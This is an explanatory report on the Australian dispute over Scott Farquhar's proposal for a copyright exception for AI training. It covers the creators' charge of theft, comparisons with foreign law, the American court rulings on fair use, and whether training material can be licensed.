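# Australian creators' opposition to Scott Farquhar's AI copyright exception

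## What Scott Farquhar proposed and what Australian copyright law allows

Australian copyright law lets the copyright owner of a book, song or news article decide who may copy it, subject to a short list of exceptions. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn patterns from large collections of text, music or images involves copying those works. None of the exceptions was written with such copying in mind. In July 2025 Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, asked the government to change the law so that developers could train models without the owners' permission. Authors, musicians, publishers and news organisations opposed him then, and again when he returned to the subject in June 2026.

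Farquhar made the request on 30 July 2025 at the National Press Club in Canberra, where he spoke as chair of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group with more than 150 member companies. The council's *About Us* page lists Atlassian, Canva, Google Australia and Microsoft Australia among its founders. He was therefore speaking for some of the firms whose AI training the creators object to, as well as for local companies. Some press reports, including one in The Guardian, mistakenly called him the council's chief executive. *Meeting with Scott Farquhar, Chair of the Tech Council of Australia* (2026), a Department of Industry, Science and Resources briefing for two ministers, shows that Damian Kassabgi held that job at the time.

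Farquhar raised copyright in the part of his speech about data centres. He wanted Australia to host them for the whole of Southeast Asia. Singapore had stopped approving new ones because it was running out of power and land, and Australia has plenty of both. Companies choosing a site also consider building costs, skilled labour, chip supply and the country's laws. Farquhar thought Australia did well on these but still had some barriers, and he named copyright first. In the edited text of the speech, *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia's AI future and techno optimism* (2025), his "first ask" is for the attorney-general to amend the Copyright Act urgently "to look at fair use and text data mining exceptions".

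Fair use is an open-ended defence in United States law that courts apply case by case. A text and data mining (TDM) exception is a specific rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis, here including AI training, without the owner's permission. Farquhar did not choose between them or say in the speech whether creators could opt out.

In its strongest form, Farquhar's case is that AI companies can avoid Australia's copyright rule by training their models elsewhere. The United States and Europe allow at least some training without a licence and Australia does not, so even companies founded in Australia have reason to train abroad. The copying that Australian creators might have charged for then happens overseas. Farquhar called this "a perverse situation" in which copyright holders see no extra money and the country loses the investment. If he is right, creators would lose very little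 more under an exception than they already have. Official reviews had also recommended change in 2014 and 2016, so he could present his request as overdue.

Farquhar said that fixing copyright "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment" but offered no published estimate. The one large figure in his speech, up to $115 billion a year for the economy by 2030, comes from Tech Council research on the effect of Australian businesses adopting existing AI tools. Businesses can adopt those tools regardless of where developers trained the models.

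### Copying, permission and place

Farquhar was close to right on the basic legal position. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the ideas and facts free for anyone to use. But a computer has to copy a work before it can learn anything from it. The Australian Law Reform Commission, or ALRC (2013), borrowed from American scholars the example of a program that searches *Moby-Dick* and finds that "whale" appears 1,119 times and "dinosaur" not once. Nobody owns those counts, but the program had to copy the novel to make them, and only the copyright owner may do that or license someone else to. Training an AI model also begins with copying, on a far larger scale. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, explained in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that the developer needs permission even if the copy is temporary.

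Australia's main copyright exceptions are called fair dealing. The use must be fair and must serve one of the purposes listed in the Copyright Act, which include research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, news reporting and giving access to people with a disability. Under American fair use, a court can excuse copying for any purpose, whether or not the statute lists it, after weighing four factors.

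Research or study is the purpose in Australian law that comes closest to AI training, but the ALRC doubted that it was broad enough. Data mining often requires copying whole works, while the Act refers only to a "reasonable portion". CSIRO, the national science agency, told the Productivity Commission that researchers cannot rely on the exception with confidence. A company building a commercial chatbot has an even weaker claim to it.

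All of this applies only to copying in Australia, because section 36 of the Copyright Act defines infringement as something a person does in Australia without the owner's licence. Under the Berne Convention, an 1886 copyright treaty to which Australia, the United States and most other countries belong, each member must protect authors from other members as it protects its own. The extent of that protection depends on the law of the country where the owner claims it, which is usually the country where the copying took place. Australian law therefore governs when a company copies an American novel in Sydney, but a Melbourne author whose novel is copied in a data centre in Virginia has to sue there under American law.

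This part of the law strengthens Farquhar's argument. A developer training a model in Sydney would need permission for everything in its collection that is still in copyright, wherever the authors live. Moving the training to Virginia would put the whole collection, including Australian books, under American law. Few figures exist on where training happens, but the Productivity Commission cited an estimate that in May 2025 the United States had just under three quarters of the world's computing power of the kind used for training. The countries outside the United States, China and the European Union, including Australia, together had a little under 7%.

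Under the same rule, an Australian exception would also cover American and British works copied in Australia, which is why the dispute drew in people who have never published there. When the government was considering other changes in October 2026, the American publishers' body News/Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories wrote to the prime minister on behalf of copyright owners "across the world". The convention lets members make exceptions to the right of reproduction only in special cases, and these exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

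### Whether Australia is an outlier

Developers can choose where to copy works for training, so Farquhar's argument depends on how freely other countries allow it. He told the Press Club that Australia's laws were "out of sync with the rest of the world" and that the country remained an outlier. The comparison below draws on the Productivity Commission's two 2025 reports and, for Britain, on later news in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (Stan, 2026).

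| Place | Rule | Commercial training without a licence? | Main condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use, in statute since 1976 | Sometimes; courts decide case by case | More than 40 cases against AI developers were under way in May 2025 |
| European Union | Two TDM exceptions since 2019, one for scientific research and one general | Yes, under the general exception, unless the owner opts out | No standard way of opting out |
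| United Kingdom | TDM exception since 2014 | No; non-commercial research only | A plan for a commercial exception with an opt-out met strong opposition, and campaigners helped to stop it |
| Japan | Exception for "non-enjoyment" uses, in force since 2019 | Yes, where the user treats the work as data | The user must not be consuming the work as a work |
| Singapore | Exception for computational data analysis since 2021, besides fair use | Yes | The user needs lawful access to the work |
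| Australia | Fair dealing, a closed list | No | Research or study may cover some non-commercial work |

Farquhar was right that America and Europe have "fair use or exceptions for text and data mining". Australia has neither. But developers can't safely assume that they may train on copyrighted work for free in America or Europe. No American statute says they may. A developer who is sued can argue fair use, but by the end of 2025 few appeal courts had ruled on that argument, and the Supreme Court had not. In Europe, a court endorsed the view in *Kneschke v LAION* (2024) that the general exception for text and data mining covers AI training, and the EU's AI Act supports that view. However, a study for the European Parliament concluded that legislators had never designed the exception for training on this scale, and urged them to say explicitly that it does not apply.

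Britain counts against the claim that Australia is an outlier, because companies there also need a licence to train AI commercially. The Productivity Commission knew of only one country, Singapore, that had introduced its exception with AI training in mind. It also found that no country had added a new exception since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. IFRRO (2025), the international federation of collecting societies for text and images, called the foreign rules "widely varied and unsettled", which seems fair.

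Australian copyright law is stricter on AI training than the law in the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but how much stricter depends on lawsuits and opt-out rules that were unsettled when Farquhar spoke. An AI company that trains in California has a defence to argue and might win, while one that trains in Sydney would have almost no defence. Some opponents have understated this difference. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, told country newspaper publishers in November 2026 that copyright law seems to treat AI companies no differently in Australia than in America or other countries.

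The two Australian reviews he cites support his case for fair use better than his case for text and data mining. The first, the ALRC's *Copyright and the digital economy* (2014), made 30 recommendations, chiefly that Australia adopt fair use. Each instance of data mining would then have had to pass the fairness test. The ALRC considered and rejected a separate exception for mining, and it declined to list mining as an example of fair use. It thought a commercial purpose would generally count against the user. So would the availability of a licence on reasonable terms, especially where the use was commercial and did not give the work a new purpose or character. The licensing deals of the 2020s might well meet those conditions. The ALRC wanted a new fair dealing exception for "incidental or technical use" only if the government rejected fair use.

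The second review, the Productivity Commission's 2016 report on intellectual property, recommended replacing the closed list with what the law firm Mallesons summarised as "a broad and open-ended fair use exception". The Copyright Agency is a collecting society, which licenses many creators' works together and passes the fees on to them. Its list of the report's copyright recommendations starts with fair use and includes no separate exception for text and data mining. Both reviews also came years before chatbots could write short stories. The ALRC had in mind researchers searching journal articles for links between genes, whose results would not compete with the articles. A model that writes prose may compete with the prose it learned from, and that competition would be relevant under the ALRC's own test.

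### The Productivity Commission's version

On 5 August 2025, six days after the speech, the Productivity Commission published an interim report that asked for views on a similar but narrower exception than Farquhar's, though it made no recommendation. The government had indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt fair use, so the Commission instead considered adding text and data mining to the fair dealing list. A developer would still have had to show that its use was fair, and the Commission said the exception would not be a "blank cheque".

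The Commission was also much less hopeful than Farquhar about the gains. Developers train the large models overseas, and the Commission was unsure whether an exception would change that. Australians would keep using those models either way. It thought an exception might make a difference for smaller, specialised models, which research institutions or medical technology firms could build in Australia.

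People nevertheless answered the two proposals as if they were one. On 6 August an interviewer asked the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, about Farquhar's plan, calling it the issue "that's being discussed today" (Treasury, 2025). A newsletter, The Weekly Cybers, headed its item on the interim report "Productivity Commission sides with the tech bros". Farquhar kept the subject in the news with a television interview on the ABC's *7.30* the following week. The confusion is understandable because both proposals would have let developers copy without asking, but the Commission had been collecting ideas since January and is unlikely to have taken this one from him. Many of the best-known objections respond to the Commission and never mention Farquhar. In the recording industry's statement of 5 August, for example, ARIA (2025) called the interim report's idea "ill-considered and contrary to Australia's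 best interests".

ARIA, the Australian Recording Industry Association, represents record companies and often speaks jointly with PPCA, which licenses recordings. APRA AMCOS is the collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers. The Australian Society of Authors (2025) has about 4,200 members, who write and illustrate books of every kind, and the Australian Writers' Guild represents people who write for screen and stage. The Australian Publishers Association represents book publishers. The Copyright Agency, which collects for authors, publishers and visual artists, wrote in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that Australia needs no exception to host data centres. News Corp Australia publishes *The Australian* and many of the country's largest newspapers. Its American parent has sold OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the right to train on its journalism,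 so News Corp does not object to AI training as such.

The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions on its interim report, and hundreds of them focused on the exception. The government had already ruled out an exception when the Commission published its final report on 19 December 2025. The Commission quoted Farquhar's speech and agreed with much of his diagnosis. It wrote that Australian copyright law makes the country a less attractive place to train AI models, and that some Australian work goes into models overseas without payment. But it called removing the barrier "potentially a necessary, but not sufficient, condition", because electricity prices and skilled labour also matter. Nobody had modelled how a change in the law would affect investment in Australian training. The Commission thought the gain modelled for a commercial exception in Britain, £0.8 billion to £1.8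 billion, was "very modest" for an economy of that size.

The Commission advised that the government should spend three years watching whether licences emerge for the open web, how AI affects creators' royalties, and where foreign courts draw the limits of fair use. If those questions were still open, the government could then set up an independent review. The Commission didn't favour trying an exception first because a model trained under it would keep what it had learned, so repealing the exception would not undo the harm. If American courts read fair use narrowly, developers would need licences there too, and Australia would have given up its creators' rights to match an advantage that no longer existed.

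That postponed Farquhar's request and did not satisfy his opponents either. The Australian Writers' Guild complained on the day of publication that the Commission proposed to monitor a problem for three years when there was already clear evidence of infringement.

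## Whether training without permission is theft

Four months earlier, creators' representatives responding to the Productivity Commission had described the use of their work as theft, a stronger charge than infringement. In August 2025 the Writers' Guild and its collecting society warned in a joint statement, *Creative workers reject proposed Text and Data Mining (TDM) exceptions* (2025), that an exception would "retroactively legalise the theft" of creative workers' property, voices and images. Lucy Hayward, chief executive of the Australian Society of Authors, objected that same week to "ways to legitimise the theft" of authors' work. Josh Bornstein, a labour lawyer on the society's board, called it wage theft. Erin Madeley, who runs the media and entertainment union, said of the companies' failure to pay, "That's theft – plain and simple", as Pash (2025) reported in *Creators describe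 'absurd' copyright changes as 'theft'*.

Creators complain that developers copied books, songs and scripts without asking, gave no credit, paid nothing and then sold the resulting products. An exception would let developers keep the gain. In its September submission to the Commission, the Australian Society of Authors imagined someone who takes a neighbour's land, builds a grocery store on it and answers objections by saying the neighbourhood needs groceries. The neighbour can still refuse permission or charge rent, even if the store is useful. Of the roughly 400 authors and illustrators who had by then answered the society's survey, 98% thought AI companies should ask before training on their work and 92% wanted compensation for past use. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer such a survey, but the sample would have to be very skewed to produce those figures if the profession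 were divided.

Several authors and musicians made this case in person at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2025, again in response to the Commission. According to the society's account, *‘It’s not copy-charity. It’s copyright’* (2025), the novelist Thomas Keneally quoted his daughter Meg, also a novelist: "You have stolen our early mornings and our late evenings." Holly Rankin, who performs as Jack River, spoke of "legalising the theft of Australian culture at scale". According to Startup Daily's *AI is ‘taking money away’ from content creators, Senate committee told* (2025), the Tech Council told the committee that it had nobody available to appear, and OpenAI did not respond to its invitation.

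Michael Miller, the executive chairman of News Corp Australia, answered Farquhar by name. He spoke at the Melbourne Press Club on 8 October 2025, ten weeks after Farquhar's speech, and Mumbrella published the text as *Newscorp’s Michael Miller on ‘the Big Steal’*. If the new wave of AI were a video game, Miller said, "it would be called Grand Theft Australia". He compared an opt-out rule to letting burglars into every house that has no sign asking them to skip it.

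Indigenous creators have an objection that payment would not resolve. The rapper Briggs told the senators that an exception would undermine the cultural protocols that determine who may tell a story, and when. The Society of Authors argued that supporting Indigenous cultural sovereignty means letting traditional owners refuse to have their material used for training at all. The Writers' Guild added that people can already use public AI tools to make counterfeit First Nations art. But copyright is poorly suited to giving traditional owners a right to refuse. It generally protects an identifiable author for a limited term, so a story handed down over generations may have no copyright owner who could refuse. Keeping the present law would still let living Indigenous writers and painters refuse, but it would leave much of the older material as exposed as it is now.

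### Theft and infringement

Copying a book is not legally theft. Victoria's Crimes Act, for example, defines stealing as dishonestly appropriating someone's property, intending to permanently deprive them of it. A novelist whose book is in a training set still has the book and can still sell it. The United States Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Dowling v United States* (1985), when it ruled that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not stolen goods.

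The legal wrong is infringement, which requires neither dishonesty nor a lost sale. But the Society of Authors accepts that, as far as it knows, developers copied the books in the United States, so the question falls under American law. That is an obstacle for the artists whom The Queenslander's *Artists eye class action over AI copyright ‘theft’* (2026) reported to be considering legal action in November 2026.

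It also makes "retroactively legalise" a poor description of an exception. An Australian exception would presumably apply from the day it took effect, and would not protect a company that an author had sued in California. The society's word, "legitimise", is fairer, because Parliament would be approving, for the future, what creators condemn companies for having done.

As a moral charge, "theft" means that a company took for its own profit something the creator had the right to grant or refuse, whether or not the Crimes Act would call it theft. The comparison with land is imperfect, because a store occupies the ground it is built on, while training a model leaves the novel intact. The novelist loses a fee and a say in how her work is used. Whether she was entitled to either is in dispute, since copyright exceptions help to define what an owner owns. For example, a satirist who borrows a few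 lines of a song is not a thief, because the law never gave the songwriter the right to stop it. Calling training theft therefore doesn't by itself show that Parliament should refuse an exception. The charge is stronger against past training, since Australian creators had no reason at the time to think that their rights didn't extend to AI. Politicians have used the word too. A Senate committee wrote of "unprecedented theft" in 2024, and the prime minister used the word in July 2026, as Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* records.

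### The evidence that developers used Australian work

Most of the evidence about books concerns Library Genesis, or LibGen, an online pirate library of more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. After The Atlantic published a tool for searching it in March 2025, almost 1,900 authors told the Society of Authors that they had found some 12,000 of their books there. Sally Rippin, the Australian Children's Laureate, found 67 of hers.

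A listing in LibGen proves that somebody pirated the book. American court cases established that Meta and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both downloaded books from LibGen in bulk, so at least one AI company probably copied any given listed book. It is less certain that a particular model learned from it, because Anthropic trained on selected subsets of its collection and kept other books without using them for training. The society's statement that Meta "used" all 12,000 is therefore slightly stronger than a search result can support.

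The evidence about music came in June 2026, when The Atlantic made four datasets of songs searchable. The two largest contain 12 million and 9 million tracks, and the others more than 100,000 each, according to techyes' summary of the investigation, *The atlantic searchable database music ai training data* (2026). Three of the four consist of links to YouTube or Spotify, so a developer has to download the songs separately. The Daily Aus, in *Australia’s most famous songs are being used to train AI*, counted more than 1,000 results for Kylie Minogue, 521 for Sia and 234 for INXS. Paul Dempsey, the singer of Something for Kate, told the news agency AAP that he found the band's entire catalogue and his solo songs, as reported in Michael West Media's *Aussie music stars sing out against big AI song scrape* (2026).

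Some headlines claimed more than this. The Music, an Australian magazine, pointed out that a song in the datasets has not necessarily been used in training. People have downloaded the datasets thousands of times, and most of the downloaders are unknown, though Google and Stability AI have confirmed in research papers that they used the datasets. This is good evidence that developers trained on collections containing Australian songs, but weak evidence that any particular song was used to train a commercial music generator. Developers could settle the matter by publishing what they trained on, which is one reason the Society of Authors wants the law to require disclosure.

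### Farquhar's four answers

On the ABC's *7.30* on 12 August 2025, Sarah Ferguson asked Farquhar how he would explain to Australian artists that using their material without payment was not theft. He gave four answers during the interview.

Farquhar first said that the benefits of large language models outweigh "those issues". That may be true, but it is an argument for having the models, which few of his opponents want to abolish. To justify free use, he would have to show that the benefits depend on it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher and author, told the Senate hearing that training without permission was not technically necessary and that companies did it because of commercial rivalry. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives Farquhar more support. It argued that having to pay for training material could be an insurmountable barrier to making generative AI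 profitable, though it did not conclude that creators should work for free. If that is right, free use is a subsidy from writers and musicians to AI companies, and it is fair to ask why they should provide it.

Farquhar's second answer was that copyright already has exceptions, including for news and satire. He is right, so owners are not always entitled to be asked. But those exceptions are narrow for a reason. A critic has to quote the book under review, and a satirist can hardly expect a licence from the target. Neither usually needs the whole work, and the result seldom replaces it. An AI developer copies millions of entire works and doesn't need any particular one. Parliament could add another exception, but the existing ones don't show that it should add this one. Tim Burrowes, who publishes the media newsletter Unmade, complained that Farquhar could not say why the same treatment for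 AI would make the world better, and called his contribution to the debate "ironically light on intellect" (Burrowes, 2025).

In his third answer, Farquhar said that if someone uses "an AI song creator" to make something new, "that's probably fair use", and he compared this to musicians drawing on earlier ones. Ferguson replied that those musicians had at least bought the album. Farquhar had not distinguished using the tool from building it. The user may be making something new, but the company had already copied the songs to build the tool, and may have paid for none of them.

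Ferguson then asked whether Farquhar would have minded a new business taking Atlassian's intellectual property in its early days. Farquhar said he would object if someone used it "to compete with me", but not if they used all the world's software to help people write better software, according to Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it’s cool to lift Atlassian’s IP* (2025). His answer is consistent, and more generous than many chief executives would give. But a software company would lose less from such copying than a novelist would. Atlassian can keep code on its own servers and charge customers for hosting, support and updates, whereas a novelist has to publish the work that others copy and often has little else to sell.

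This last answer is the most important of the four because it concedes a principle. If competing use is wrong, Farquhar and the creators disagree partly about a factual question, whether the output of AI models competes with the work they learned from. In Unmade's *Grand theft Australia* that October, Burrowes recalled thinking that Farquhar had argued so badly that the push for an exception was dead. But American judges have been taking the question of competition seriously.

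### What American courts have decided

A court deciding whether a use is fair weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character;
2. the nature of the work, with novels and songs getting stronger protection than factual writing;
3. how much of the work the user took;
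4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The US Supreme Court called the fourth factor the most important in 1985, but since 1994 it has stressed that judges must weigh all four together. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v Goldsmith* (2023), it also limited how far novelty can excuse copying. Warhol's portrait of the singer Prince looked quite unlike the photograph it was based on, but his foundation lost on the first factor because it had licensed the portrait to a magazine for much the same purpose as the photograph served. Creating "something new to the world", in Farquhar's phrase, is therefore not enough to establish fair use under the US law he admires.

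The first ruling on AI training came in February 2025. Ross Intelligence had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search tool for lawyers. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, chiefly because Ross meant to compete with Thomson Reuters. Farquhar's test would give the same result. But the tool found existing judgments and did not generate text, and Ross appealed.

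Two rulings on chatbots followed in June. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and fair, and he allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, and he wrote that buying a book later would not absolve it if it "earlier stole" the book online. He thus used the creators' word for the downloading but not for the training, a distinction close to the one Ferguson drew when she mentioned buying the album.

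Two days later, in *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A model can flood the market with competing works even if none of them copies a sentence, and he thought this dilution could defeat a fair use defence. The 13 authors lost because they presented almost no evidence of dilution. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more competing books. Both were trial judges, so neither ruling binds other courts.

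Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. UTS calculated that damages could have topped US$900 billion, when the company's annual revenue was US$5 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, about US$3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. The settlement shows that piracy can be extremely expensive, but it left in place Alsup's finding that the training itself was fair, although creators often cite it as proof that AI companies must pay for training. It also gave Anthropic no permission for future use, and it covered only books registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which excluded unregistered Australian titles.

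### Whether the output competes

The Society of Authors gave examples of AI-generated substitutes for human authors' books. Sellers on Amazon offered AI-generated titles that traded on Richard Osman's *Thursday Murder Club*, and the American writer Jane Friedman found at least five that traded on her name. Someone calling himself "A.I. Maverick" published at least 20 titles in two months of 2025. These cases show that substitutes exist, but not how many readers chose one over a human author's book, and the society conceded that such books might not sell well. It feared that they would push real books down search results and take a share of sales in a trade where authors earn an average of $18,200 a year from their writing. This is the dilution Chhabria described, and it is just as hard to measure in Australia.

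News publishers can measure their losses more easily. The society cited a finding that a website that used to rank first in a search can lose 79% of its traffic when its link appears below Google's AI summary. But much of this harm comes from a system that retrieves current articles and summarises them when a user searches, which is separate from training a model on old articles. An exception for training need not allow this, and Japan's cultural agency says its exception does not cover generating answers from retrieved material in this way. Publishers could also defeat a training exception and still lose readers to summaries. Miller's figure of 161 news outlets closed in the five years to March 2024 is weaker evidence, because most of that period came before AI summaries existed.

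The best-known Australian forecast for music comes from a report that APRA AMCOS commissioned and published in August 2024. It estimated that generative AI put 23% of music creators' income at risk, according to Limelight's *Works by Australian musical and literary figures discovered in major AI datasets* (2026). That income may not all be lost, and APRA AMCOS, which collects songwriters' royalties, has an interest in a high number. The forecast is also more than two years old, and the tools have improved enormously since then. A fully licensed song generator would presumably threaten much of the same income, so the figure measures the effect of the technology more than the effect of training without permission. Farquhar's side has no rival estimate, and the Productivity Commission admitted at the Senate hearing that it had not modelled what an exception would do to the creative economy.

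### One songwriter's catalogue

Suppose a songwriter has recorded a hundred songs. A company copies them without asking, along with 12 million other tracks, and trains a model that writes songs on request. One subscriber orders a jingle for a café. Another asks for a ballad in the songwriter's style and releases it on a streaming service. A third receives a song whose chorus is almost identical to one of the songwriter's.

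Farquhar would presumably approve of the jingle and object to the copied chorus. The ballad is harder for him because it is a new song that a person made with an AI song creator, a use he defended, but it also competes with her for listeners, which he said would be an issue. He did not explain which should take priority. The company also cannot apply his test when it needs to, because it copies the songs before any subscriber has asked for anything.

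Her hundred songs are about one in every 120,000 in the collection, and the model would produce much the same jingle without them. If she used to earn her living from jingles, the generator may have ended her career, but she could hardly prove that using her songs caused this. Every other songwriter in the collection is in the same position. A rule against using "my" work to compete "directly with me" therefore does not cover harm caused by pooling everyone's work.

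In the creators' view, the company wronged the songwriter when it copied her songs without asking, whatever its subscribers did later. If the copying took place in Sydney, it would infringe her copyright under Australian law. She still couldn't stop the ballad merely for imitating her style, because copyright does not protect style. If the copying took place in Virginia, she would have to hope for a judge who reasons like Vince Chhabria, and bring the evidence of market harm that the authors suing Meta lacked.

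The creators' test is much easier to apply, but it may be stricter than some of them want. Under it, a company would also be in the wrong if it copied the same hundred songs to build a program that identifies the key of a piece of music, even though that program competes with no songwriter. The songwriter could license that use for very little, if the company could find her and the owners of the other 12 million tracks and agree a price with them all.

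## Whether AI training can be licensed and whether copyright law deters investment

At the Australian Financial Review's AI Summit in Sydney on 2 June 2026, Farquhar said that anyone training a model in Australia would have to "cut a deal with every single recording artist in the entire world", and that without a change in the law "it is impossible". The Music's *ARIA, APRA AMCOS Heads Respond To Calls For Pro-AI Copyright Overhaul* reported that he also said deals with "five media companies in Australia", or with Australian recording artists, would not solve the problem. He said the government had to act soon "because data centres will go elsewhere, and it'll be a very sad day".

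Two music executives answered Farquhar by name. In a statement from ARIA (2026) the same afternoon, chief executive Annabelle Herd called the claim about recording artists "nonsense" and said that four deals would license around 80% of the world's sound recordings. In a statement from APRA AMCOS (2026) the next day, chief executive Dean Ormston said his organisation had a century of experience licensing each new technology, from radio to social media, and that the real obstacle was that "the major AI platforms don't want to pay". He also argued that copyright has little to do with where companies build data centres. Farquhar had not replied two days after the summit, and neither he nor the Tech Council appears to have published a reply since.

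### How companies license music

A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody and words) and usually belongs to the songwriters or their music publisher. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record label. A streaming service such as Spotify needs permission for both, but it doesn't ask each singer because labels' contracts with their artists generally let them license the recordings. One agreement can therefore cover a label's whole catalogue, and the label pays the artists their share. Herd told a podcast that most of these agreements are global and include Australian artists, according to Mediaweek's *‘Receipt for robbery’*. Her four deals would be with Universal, Sony, Warner and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels.

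Herd gave no source for the 80%. She probably meant a share of the market, since the three big labels earn roughly two thirds of the world's recorded-music revenue and Merlin claims about 15% of the digital market for its members. The four deals would cover a smaller share of recordings, because streaming services carry an enormous number of self-uploaded tracks that hardly anyone plays, and most of those would fall outside the deals.

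This gap hardly matters to a company building a song generator. Even if the four deals covered only half of the 12 million tracks in the largest dataset that The Atlantic made searchable, the company could still train on six million songs, including most of the famous ones.

Herd's figure covers only recordings, and leaving out the compositions is a bigger omission. A song with four writers may have four publishers, each controlling a share. AMPAL, the music publishers' association, has more than 50 members, all of which license music, as do APRA AMCOS and PPCA. The big labels' parent companies also own large publishers, and collecting societies can license many of the remaining songs, so a developer might need dozens of agreements, many more than four but far fewer than one for every recording artist. Skipping them can be expensive. Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over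 song lyrics, which a deal with record labels would not cover, and the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Limelight quoted Farquhar as saying that a developer who uses American, Chinese or Korean content in Australia is "subject to Australian copyright laws". He was right, and his critics passed over the point. Deals with a few Australian companies would therefore leave most of the developer's collection unlicensed. Herd's reply works for music because the labels sell worldwide rights. But her charge that Farquhar seems to want to "rip up the Berne Convention" goes too far, since Japan, Singapore and the EU countries have all created exceptions and remain members.

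### What owners have already licensed

Herd said AI companies and labels were already signing global deals. The table lists some of the best-known agreements in music, books and news.

| Date | Owner | AI company | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | Current and archived journalism; reportedly worth more than US$250 million over five years |
| November 2024 | HarperCollins | Reportedly Microsoft | Selected non-fiction for three years, if the author agrees; US$5,000 a title, shared equally by author and publisher |
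| May 2025 | The New York Times | Amazon | Journalism and recipes, for training and for use in products; reportedly US$20 million to US$25 million a year |
| October 2025 | Universal | Udio | Recordings and compositions for a licensed song generator |
| November 2025 | Warner | Suno and Udio | Licensed song generators |
| November 2025 | Universal, Sony and Warner | Klay | A music model trained only on licensed songs |

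The Klay agreements are the best evidence against the claim that licensing is "impossible", because Klay set out to license its training music first and all three big labels agreed. Udio and Suno reached agreements with Universal and Warner only after the labels had sued them. An exception would remove the legal claim that led those two companies to negotiate, at least for copying done in Australia, which helps to explain why creators oppose it so strongly.

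Ormston complained that no major AI platform had made a genuine attempt to negotiate. Ormston and Herd were talking about different companies, so their claims do not conflict. The labels' deals are mostly with specialist music firms, while Ormston wants the makers of general-purpose models to license songwriters' work in Australia. In September 2026 APRA AMCOS told a parliamentary inquiry that none of the major platforms had asked to do so in four years. ABC News' *Anthropic Boss Makes Big Call on Australian Copyright Dispute* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not made deals with music publishers and news organisations like those some competitors had made. In July 2026 the head of the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, said Anthropic was negotiating to pay for the ABC's content. Anthropic denied this, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic denies ABC claim it is in talks to licence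 content* (2026).

### Licensing a general-purpose model

A chatbot developer would want much more than music, including books, journalism, computer code, academic papers and an enormous number of ordinary web pages. Publishers can license many of the books, though they may have to ask each author first, and large news companies can license their articles. Nobody can license the web as a whole, because a recipe blog or forum post belongs to whoever wrote it, and most of those people belong to no collecting society and may be impossible to find.

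Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, set up in August 2026, heard both sides of this argument in October. Jeffrey Bleich, a former American ambassador to Australia who is now Anthropic's special envoy, said that licensing every piece of content needed for training in Australia was "technically impossible". Trellis Data, a Canberra company, argued that Australia could build competitive models without weakening copyright, and cited its own as proof. Neely (2026), in *Technically impossible*, a short commentary that relies on Capital Brief for Trellis's position, wrote that "impossible" usually means "expensive for us". Neely also thought Bleich and Trellis could both be right, because licensing everything for a leading general-purpose model may be impractical, while licensing enough for a narrower commercial model may not be.

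Anthropic's American settlement covered about 500,000 books. Licensing that many for three years at HarperCollins's rate of US$5,000 each would cost US$2.5 billion, which one of the biggest AI companies could pay but a start-up could not. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that British AI start-ups had "absolutely no possibility" of joining in the licensing deals then being signed. Creators rarely address the possibility that requiring payment for all training material would leave the market to the companies they are angriest with.

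Money would not solve the problem of the dishwasher post. Ormston answered that such material doesn't matter much, because the models' value comes from professional songs, novels and screenplays, not "blog posts or social media commentary". If he is right, a developer could license the professional catalogues and do without the rest. But he gave no evidence, and Matthew Sinclair, another witness at the British hearing, described some models as trained on "billions, if not trillions, of websites".

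In June 2025, a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of training text that was either out of copyright or free for anyone to reuse. Two small models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 2 model of the same size. Developers can therefore train a useful model without infringing copyright, but this experiment does not show that they can match the best current models this way.

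Trellis's example is weaker than it looked in October. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reported that Agentaus 1, a new model Trellis released in November, reuses a tokeniser from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A tokeniser breaks text into pieces that a model can process. Trellis said that a tokeniser contains no knowledge and that reusing one is standard practice. But the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that Agentaus 1 gave some answers in DeepSeek's exact words, and suspects that Trellis built it on top of a DeepSeek model. Trellis did not comment when asked. If the suspicion is correct, DeepSeek did most of the copying outside Australia, and Agentaus 1 is little evidence of whether a company could train such a model from scratch under Australian law.

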